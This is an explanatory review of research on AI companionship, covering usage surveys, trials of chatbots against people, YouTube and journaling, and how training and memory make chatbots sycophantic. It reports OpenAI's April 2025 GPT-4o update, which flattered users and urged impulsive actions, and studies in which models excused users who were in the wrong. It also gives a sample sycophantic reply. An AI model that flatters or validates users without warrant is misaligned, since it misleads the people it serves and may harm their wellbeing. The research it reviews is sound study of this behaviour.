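# Long-term psychological effects of sycophantic, personalised AI companionship: what is known and what is unmeasured

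## What AI companionship is and how its effects are studied

AI companionship is the use of a chatbot for friendship, romance, emotional support or company. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce a fitting reply. Companion chatbots are built for companionship. Replika, for example, gives each user a lasting character to talk to, while Character.AI offers many invented characters. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots, which people use for writing, searching and programming, but many users also confide in them.

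*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2016 to January 2026, calls the two types "companion-first" and "assistant-first" and treats both as possible companions. A product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found that humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance attracted users of both. The term AI companionship therefore describes a use, which includes telling ChatGPT about a divorce every night but not opening Replika only to draft short stories.

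An AI companion replies to the user and can tailor its replies to them, unlike passive content (video, text or audio). Personalisation means adapting replies to one user based on stored memories, past conversations or an inferred profile. Relationship-seeking is chatbot behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest. It often includes self-disclosure, which means sharing private thoughts, feelings or experiences. Users self-disclose too, but a chatbot's disclosures are made up.

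Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image when this is not warranted. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she read her partner's private messages while he slept, found nothing, and now feels sick about it. A sycophantic chatbot might reply, "You were protecting yourself. Anyone in your position would have looked, and you have nothing to apologise for." A non-sycophantic one might reply, "That sounds like a miserable night, and the worry must have been building for a while. Reading his messages was still a breach of his trust. Would you be able to tell him what you were afraid of?"

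Both replies are kind, but they differ in what they say about her conduct, so warmth and sycophancy need to be measured separately. If she had confessed to something harmless, the first reply would have been accurate and therefore not sycophantic. Personalisation can make the same flattery more persuasive. For example, a chatbot that remembers an earlier conversation could add that she had every right to check because her last boyfriend lied to her.

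Besides changes in mood and loneliness, researchers look for social displacement, separation distress and problematic use. Social displacement occurs when time or attention that a person gave to other people goes to a technology instead. Separation distress is sadness or discomfort when conversations with the chatbot end or the user loses access to it. Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. Researchers measure problematic use with questionnaires, but a high score is not a diagnosis.

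### How common it is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults whose make-up matched the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures matter more for long-term effects, because the 33% includes people who tried it once. Of the 33%, most (68%) had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 50-year-old's odds were a little over half of a 20-year-old's. The sample may lean towards people who like the technology, because everyone in it had agreed to take part in a study of conversations with AI.

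Figures for American adults look much lower or about as high, depending on the survey. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In that survey, 20% of chatbot users said yes when asked whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 8% said yes to "for companionship". About half of American adults use chatbots, so these figures equal 10% and 4% of all adults. Some people will have said yes to both questions, so the share of all adults who do either is between 10% and 14%. Both uses are much more common among younger adults. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), also from Pew, reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

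Three months later, Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users. The rate was 38% among people aged 30 to 49, slightly above the 36% for those under 30. Much of the difference from Pew's figures probably comes from a broad definition. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University institute behind the survey, counts people who have used language models for "social, emotional and personal purposes", and "personal" covers many uses. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), a third of these users consider their AI a friend. That is about 9% of adults online, which is close to Pew's figures.

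The figures for American teenagers differ even more. The result that journalists and researchers have repeated most comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), based on a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Slides by Robb, one of the survey's authors, give the exact share as 72%. As Futurism reported, the survey defined companions as tools that take on a persona, as opposed to general-use chatbots, and over half of the teenagers used one at least a few times a month. But only 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes practising conversation and role-play, and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives 12% for emotional or mental health support.

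*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, February 2026) reports that Pew's own survey of teenagers also found 12% using AI for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. The two surveys' headline figures are far apart, at 72% and 12%, but their results agree when the questions are nearly the same. This agreement could be partly luck, since one survey asked about persona-based tools and the other about chatbots in general.

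Younger children do this as well. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% (roughly 32% of the whole sample) had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. According to SSRS's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm reached the children through their parents, which may have made some of them less frank. Outside the United States, the largest recent survey is Gallup's, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

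Wording can also affect a figure in less obvious ways. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of American teenagers said that they *or someone they know* had had an AI companion in the past year. A single student with an AI companion could lead a whole class to answer yes. The paper also cites an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional. This doesn't directly measure the share of people who have such conversations, because someone who confides in Claude once a week and asks it for code forty times a day adds little to the figure.

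Survey results may also be skewed by who chooses to respond. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts losses at every stage from the first invitation to the last questionnaire, was 3%. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population on traits such as age and education, but they cannot do this for a trait with no known population figure. Loneliness may be such a trait, and one that affects both who uses a companion and who fills in a questionnaire.

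### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Surveys like these can show that companion users are lonelier, or happier, than other people. They cannot show that the chatbot made them so.

A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness may reflect reverse causation, in which lonely people seek out chatbots. Common Sense Media found that children who used AI more tended to be lonelier. It suggested that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that reliance on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping. Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, said the link in their own data could also run in either direction, and added that other circumstances might explain it.

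Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both of the things that seem connected. For example, a man who moves to a new city for work may become lonely and download a companion app in the same month, both because of the move. Researchers can adjust statistically for the confounders they have measured, but no study measures all of them.

An observational longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly without assigning how much they use a chatbot. It can show whether loneliness rose before or after chatbot use, which helps address reverse causation. Confounding remains a problem because an event such as a divorce between two questionnaires can alter both loneliness and chatbot use.

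Random assignment deals with both problems at the outset. If a teacher testing a new textbook lets pupils choose their book, the keen ones may all take the new one, and the marks will partly reflect keenness. Tossing a coin for each pupil instead would spread keen and idle pupils about evenly across the two books. A randomised trial of chatbots likewise assigns people to conditions by chance, so that with enough participants the groups differ systematically only in the condition. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned participants to chatbots with stronger or weaker relationship-seeking behaviour, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

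A trial measures only the difference between its conditions. Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one does not directly show whether either is better than no chatbot, or than a phone call to a friend. Trials are also somewhat artificial. Participants in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday because the study required it, which may not resemble the experience of someone who chooses a companion, names it and talks to it late into the night.

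To compare results from different questionnaires, researchers often convert them into standardised effects, which express a difference or an association in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. For a difference between two groups the formula is

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation.

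Suppose two school classes take the same test, one averages 73 points and the other 70, and the standard deviation is 15. Then d = 3/15 = 0.2, which researchers by convention call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a pupil picked at random from the higher-scoring class will outscore one picked at random from the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For associations, the corresponding number is β. A β of 0.2 between hours of use and loneliness would mean that people one standard deviation higher in use score 0.2 standard deviations higher in loneliness, with the other factors in the model held constant. In an observational study, β describes a pattern among people, not the result of adding hours to someone's day, and it is subject to all the problems above. A small effect can still matter if hundreds of millions of people experience it, or if an average near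 zero combines large harm to a few with slight benefit to many.

Attrition, the loss of participants between the start and end of a study, can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the 2,028 participants finished, which is a good rate for a month of daily sessions, and a little over 220 did not. The dropout rate in each group matters more than the overall rate, because if people who found their chatbot upsetting quit more often than people who found it dull, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

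### Three time scales

The effects of AI companionship could appear after one conversation, over weeks, or over a year or more. Researchers can measure the immediate effect on mood by asking about it within a minute of the last message. For changes over weeks, they repeat questionnaires on attachment, loneliness or time with friends. A single trial can cover both periods; Kirk and colleagues, for example, took daily, weekly and monthly measures. Over a year or more, the outcomes of interest include friendships made or dropped, habits of handling conflict and, for teenagers, learning social skills.

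Evidence about effects on one of these time scales does not settle what happens on another. A glass of wine relaxes most people on the evening they drink it, but that does not show what ten years of nightly drinking would do. Conversations that comfort someone today might, over months, make it easier to face friends or easier to avoid them. An effect that appears after four weeks might fade as the novelty wears off, or it might accumulate. Likewise, the conversations may have made many bad evenings better even if loneliness has not changed after a year.

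Long-term effects are the least studied. Li and colleagues, who mapped 58 sources, describe the evidence on long-term loneliness and on the displacement of human relationships as thin. They also point out that companies keep changing the models, the instructions behind them and their memory features, which becomes a bigger problem the longer a study runs. A participant who uses one companion from January to December may have talked to several different systems, and averaging the results over the year makes it hard to tell which of them had the effect.

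## Companion chatbots compared with videos and with people

Whether a chatbot helps a lonely person depends partly on what that person would otherwise have done. Many would have watched a video and some would have messaged a friend, and researchers have compared companion chatbots with both. The main reason to expect a chatbot to differ from a video is that the chatbot replies.

### Why a reply might matter

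Suppose a man is relieved when his father dies after a long illness, and ashamed of that relief. A video about grief is the same whatever he feels, but a companion chatbot can respond to the relief and shame he describes, and he may feel understood. People tend to tell more to a listener who seems to understand them, so he may next mention a quarrel that he and his father never settled. The chatbot can then respond to something more personal, which may lead him to tell it still more.

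The sense of being understood drives this cycle. Psychologists call it perceived partner responsiveness, a person's belief that a partner understands them, values their point of view and cares about them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) defines a closely related idea, "feeling heard", as the perception that someone comprehends one's thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. The paper cites research on human listeners in which feeling heard reduced loneliness after people disclosed a social rejection, and in which four weeks of short, empathetic phone calls also reduced loneliness. Since both concepts are about perception, a chatbot could in principle produce the same effect without understanding anything.

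Some evidence supports the individual steps. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be either a human or a chatbot. Participants' feelings afterwards were affected by how supportive the partner was, but not by whether they thought it was human. There is less evidence that disclosure grows over time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* reports interviews with 15 users whose accounts moved from first contact through escalation to bonding. These accounts fit the cycle but cannot show how often it happens.

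Bonds with media figures have traditionally been one-way, or parasocial. A viewer may feel close to a singer or television character who does not know the viewer exists. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares AI companions with celebrities, objects, pets and people on seven features that might strengthen attachment. AI companions have all seven, including replying, seeming empathetic and being available at any hour, while celebrities have only one, an apparent inner life. These are one author's judgements about typical cases, and a count of features does not measure the strength of a bond.

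Chatbots also differ less from passive content than they seem to, because both can adapt to the user and attract attachment. If the grieving man lingers on videos about bereavement, a recommendation feed such as YouTube's will show him more of them, and one may describe his mixed feelings so exactly that he feels understood. People can also become deeply attached to someone who never replies, as when Reddit users mourned the basketball player Kobe Bryant, a case that De Freitas cites.

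The remaining difference is that a chatbot replies to what the user has just told it, while a feed chooses among videos made for many viewers, mostly based on what the user has watched. The user can also correct the chatbot if it misunderstands. Some researchers doubt that this is enough to make people feel known. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), says that people get this feeling from talking to a person but not from talking to a chatbot.

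### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

De Freitas and colleagues first examined reviews on Apple's App Store. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika reviews, against 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews, and the Replika reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings (4.73 stars on average, against 3.96). This suggests that lonely people seek out companion apps and that many are pleased with them. It cannot show that the apps made them less lonely, since people write reviews for many reasons.

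The team then ran a randomised trial in April 2023 with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube, or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with the same AI companion but believed it was human. The chatbot, "Jessie", ran on a version of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. In the table, d compares the same people before and after, and a positive d means loneliness fell.

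| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| AI companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

Loneliness fell in the three chat groups and in the YouTube group, but only the falls in the chat groups were statistically significant. The paper concludes that an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as another person does and better than YouTube. YouTube was a fairly demanding comparison because its feed is personalised and participants could read and write comments, which made it, if anything, less passive than watching television.

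The groups were small, however. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 3.1 with YouTube. The first fall was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but this does not establish that the two differ. The trial also gives only weak evidence that the chatbot worked as well as another person. With around 50 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation, so the chatbot could have been moderately better or worse than the human partners. Those partners were strangers doing a paid task, and talking to a friend might have helped more.

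Two features of the design also weakened the random assignment. If no human partner joined within a minute, the software moved the participant to the group with the disguised chatbot. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed the chatbot was human. They had also excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

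Participants expected to feel lonelier after using the chatbot than they did. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such low expectations may put people off a useful product. But participants made the same mistake about YouTube, so it was not specific to AI.

A video differs from a companion in several ways at once, because the viewer discloses nothing and receives no reply or apparent empathy. Later experiments separated some of these differences. The chatbot also reduced loneliness more than journaling, in which people disclose but nobody answers, according to Sasin's report of a talk by De Freitas, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). The published article, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), therefore concludes that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the effect.

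The most informative of these experiments separated the effect of a chatbot's warmth from the effect of getting a reply. In May 2024 the team randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was a caring companion. The second was an assistant that would help with any topic but gave formal, unemotional answers. The third could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and had barely changed with the third chatbot. The companion reduced loneliness more than the assistant (d = 0.38) and the limited chatbot (d = 0.50).

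The groups differed far more in how heard people felt. Average ratings on a 100-point scale were 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor, feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant, and the chatbot's perceived competence accounted for much less.

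This is good evidence that the style of a reply matters, but weaker evidence that feeling heard explains the effect. The researchers randomly assigned which chatbot each participant used, but not whether the participant felt heard. Participants rated both loneliness and feeling heard after the same conversation, so a good mood could have improved both ratings. The companion also had a human name and appeared to be "writing", while the other two chatbots displayed a message about processing the request. The experiment did not separate good listening from sycophancy, which might also make people feel heard.

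Asking people about loneliness before they chat might influence what they say afterwards, so the team ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Those who talked to the companion still reported less loneliness than those who used the limited chatbot (25.6 against 36.9, d = 0.40).

### A week of daily conversations

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days and a comparison group only to rate their loneliness each day. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and kept a running summary of information about each user. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

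Loneliness fell during the conversation on each of the seven days, by 5.9 points on average (d = 0.20). It fell most on the first day and by similar amounts on the other six, so the relief did not depend entirely on novelty, at least within a week.

Over the week, however, loneliness did not fall faster among people who talked to the chatbot than among people who only answered questions. It declined from day to day in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the other. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring in themselves.

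De Freitas now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief" that does not build up across sessions. The paper's abstract changed similarly, from the claim that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" in the 2024 version to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" in the published one.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), probably because chatbot sessions took about 20 minutes instead of one or two. Analyses that included the dropouts gave similar results. The bigger limitation is that the study lasted only a week, which is long enough to see whether the benefit of a good conversation lasts several days, but too short for someone to grow distant from a friend or come to rely on the chatbot. Participants could also earn a $15 bonus for finishing, so their daily return is weak evidence that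 they would have come back by choice.

### Two weeks of texting a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) ran a longer comparison at the University of British Columbia (UBC), with 296 students in their first semester. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, for two weeks students either texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

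Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the team drew on relationship research to make Sam respond to emotions, encourage good news and ask follow-up questions. Sam also remembered earlier conversations, a point De Freitas had described as unclear. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already dated when the results came out.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot, Sam, or kept a journal. Forbes' *The Truth About Those Misleading Headlines Proclaiming That Humans Outdo AI* gives the average final loneliness scores: 1.85 for the peer group, 1.98 for the chatbot group and 2.00 for the journal group, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. Given these figures, texting Sam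 could plausibly have lowered loneliness by up to about 0.13 points compared with journaling, or raised it by up to about 0.09. Texting a peer lowered it by an estimated 0.15 points compared with journaling. The trial provides fairly good evidence that texting a peer was better than texting Sam, but it doesn't rule out that Sam helped a little.

Sam did improve students' negative moods compared with journaling. This fits the earlier experiments, which measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation. Li's team found no sign that two weeks of such conversations had changed how lonely the students were in general. The two sets of results are compatible with each other and with the one-week study, where the daily relief did not accumulate.

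The most common objection is that the human pairs met before they started texting. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that this brief meeting in the laboratory may have created some trust that Sam's users never had. The pairs also shared a campus, and according to Forbes, some went on to study together or play volleyball, which they could not have done with a chatbot. So the trial compared a chatbot with a potential friend who lived nearby, and did not isolate the effect of human versus artificial replies.

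This objection matters little for a university deciding how to help new students, because meeting in person is part of what it could offer. It is a stronger objection to the claim that a human's messages are inherently better than a chatbot's. But it cannot explain why Sam did no better than writing a sentence in a journal, because neither of those groups met a partner.

Another limitation is that most of the students were only slightly lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement, although the peer group did improve. The UBC researchers say that companion chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends.

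The researchers had an AI model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it scored Sam as more empathetic and more engaged than the human partners. If receiving responsive replies were enough, Sam should have outperformed the human partners. Li suggests that giving support matters too. The students expressed less empathy to Sam than to their human partners, and Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The trial did not vary how much support students could give, so this explanation is untested. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can introduce you to other people.

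Students could keep using their chat rooms for another week. In the peer group 33% did, compared with 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group, and about a third of the peer group had exchanged contact details. The effects of talking to peers might therefore last longer, since a new friendship can continue to reduce loneliness after a study ends, whereas most of Sam's users stopped chatting with it.

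### Lonely and isolated users

Companions may do more for people who start out lonelier. Sasin reports that lonelier participants in De Freitas's research benefited more. Part of that pattern could be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever they do in between. Hedrih (2025) describes a longer intervention with severely lonely college students in China. Loneliness fell more after one, three and five months among those who used Replika than among those who received standard psychological support activities. This result is much more favourable than Sam's, but the studies differed in the students' loneliness, the chatbot, the duration and what the comparison group was given, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

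The evidence on older people comes from surveys. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI for company, emotional expression or reassurance in the previous three months. The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 and asked how many relatives and friends participants could talk to or rely on for help.

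Users scored 1.2 points lower on loneliness than non-users with similar income, education, health, living arrangements and confidence with smartphones. The gap was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of human connectedness and 0.7 at the upper quartile. This would fit with chatbots helping most when few people are available to talk. It could also be partly because well-connected people already score near the bottom of the loneliness scale and have less room to differ.

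The overall gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, larger than any effect on loneliness in De Freitas's experiments. Those experiments measured people minutes after they had chatted, whereas a user in Guangzhou might have chatted only once in three months. Much of the gap therefore probably reflects who chooses to use AI for company. For example, a sociable widow who likes trying new things may be both less lonely and quicker to take up a chatbot. Chen and colleagues adjusted for bereavement and living alone, but they had no measure of how lonely people were before they started using AI. They also recruited through community health centres and their activities, which would tend to miss people who rarely leave home.

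*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from a large survey of Japanese adults, in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. Well-being is a broader outcome than loneliness, and the association does not establish the direction of cause. Lonely people who find a companion unhelpful may also stop using it, which would leave mostly satisfied people among the users surveyed.

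Other observational evidence is less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense chatbot use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially if they used chatbots mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their companions also tended to have lower well-being, even though disclosure is the first step in the cycle that should make them feel understood. This may be because distressed people have more to disclose.

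*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared how the Reddit posts of AI companion users and similar non-users changed over time. Users came to write more about other people and express more emotion, including grief, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study matched people on their past posts, which reduces confounding but does not remove it.

The favourable and unfavourable surveys partly answer different questions. The Guangzhou study compared users with non-users, while the Stanford researchers compared users with one another. When Chen and colleagues compared users with one another, their results were less favourable too. Among the 168 users, each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after adjusting for how often they used AI and how many people they could rely on.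 The scale covered, for example, whether people felt unsettled when the AI was unavailable and whether they struggled to limit their conversations. Here too, dependence could have caused loneliness, or loneliness could have caused dependence.

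## How chatbots adapt to a user and prolong conversations

In De Freitas's experiment, a caring chatbot made people feel heard, but the experiment could not separate the effect of good listening from that of sycophancy. How readily a chatbot agrees depends on how its maker trained it and on the user information it receives with each message. Researchers can study both factors by comparing chatbot replies, without measuring the effects on users.

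### Training on approval

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI turns a language model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and the company scores them using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

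Users may like a reply because it is right or because it agrees with them, and an approval score does not distinguish the two. Suppose a company scores replies on accuracy and approval. A frank reply gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. A company could therefore accidentally train a sycophantic chatbot by changing how much each score counts.

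OpenAI believes that something similar happened in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It thinks that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

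OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it also relied on short-term approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the mistake, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

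This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once and did not publish separate tests of each, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

Other evidence suggests a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. An AI grader rated how strongly each reply validated the user. In the dataset with the largest gap, people preferred the more validating reply 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference was for appropriate agreement, such as when the user was right.

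One result in the same data is more worrying for companionship. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a collection that recruited annotators from five countries to represent diverse values, it was −2.3 points. People who have just defended their own conduct may be poor judges of a reply that questions it. But this was one comparison among many, and the researchers did not test what a model trained on the data would learn.

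Companies also use AI models to score replies, and the scoring instructions can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write instructions for grading qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A small model trained on the resulting scores agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the instructions favoured these qualities and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to produce this effect, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that scoring instructions can introduce sycophancy, but not how much they contribute to it in commercial chatbots.

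### Training for warmth

A chatbot can become more sycophantic even if nobody scores its replies for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, then compared each model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

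The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as people often do with a companion. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four sets of unmodified questions was below 10.

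The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so retraining alone did not cause the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only those tests could miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

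Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper, that none of this required feedback from users. Training for users' approval and training for warmth can therefore separately make a model sycophantic, and a companion's maker may use both.

The experiment does not show that a kind chatbot has to be inaccurate. The team defined a warm style to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to validate whatever the user said. Training on replies that were kind but firm might have had a different result. The tests also used questions with correct answers, whereas people often ask companions for advice on whether to leave a partner or for a judgment on their own behaviour.

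### Two weeks of real conversations

All users get the same trained model, but its replies also depend on the information it receives about each of them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. On average, each student sent 90 queries over about 10 different days, producing a history of roughly 25,000 words.

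The team used these histories to measure two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being too agreeable or flattering, such as telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. A chatbot could do this without explicitly agreeing, for example by explaining an immigration policy to a conservative user only in terms they would favour.

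To test for agreement sycophancy, the researchers took 10 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 10. Five models answered a version of each conflict with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which was a summary of the student that an AI model had extracted from those conversations. Another AI model, GPT-4o, counted a reply as sycophantic only if the reply did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

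| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in 30% of replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one.

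In three of the models, the profiles had a larger effect than the conversations, which is odd because the profiles only summarised those conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the prompt that came with each profile, which told the model to personalise its reply. The study did not test the profile and the prompt separately.

Much of the increase in agreement looks like general leniency rather than flattery tailored to each student. In the two models where this was checked, a more accurate picture of a student's personality did not significantly increase agreement. In three models, agreement rose by 5 to 15 points even when the added history was unrelated conversations containing no information about the student.

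Perspective sycophancy depended more on information about the user. Students rated how closely explanations of 10 political topics matched their own views, and each student saw versions written with and without their history. History alone made no significant difference on average. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that whether such matching is excessive is a value judgement. The test covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini.

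Using an AI judge makes the agreement results less certain. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. Random errors would tend to hide differences between conditions, but if GPT-4o tended to miss gentle criticism in personalised replies, the results would exaggerate the effect of memory. ChatGPT had also rewritten the Reddit posts in more general terms, which removed details that the voters had seen. In some cases, a reasonable person reading the rewritten post might therefore disagree with the forum's verdict.

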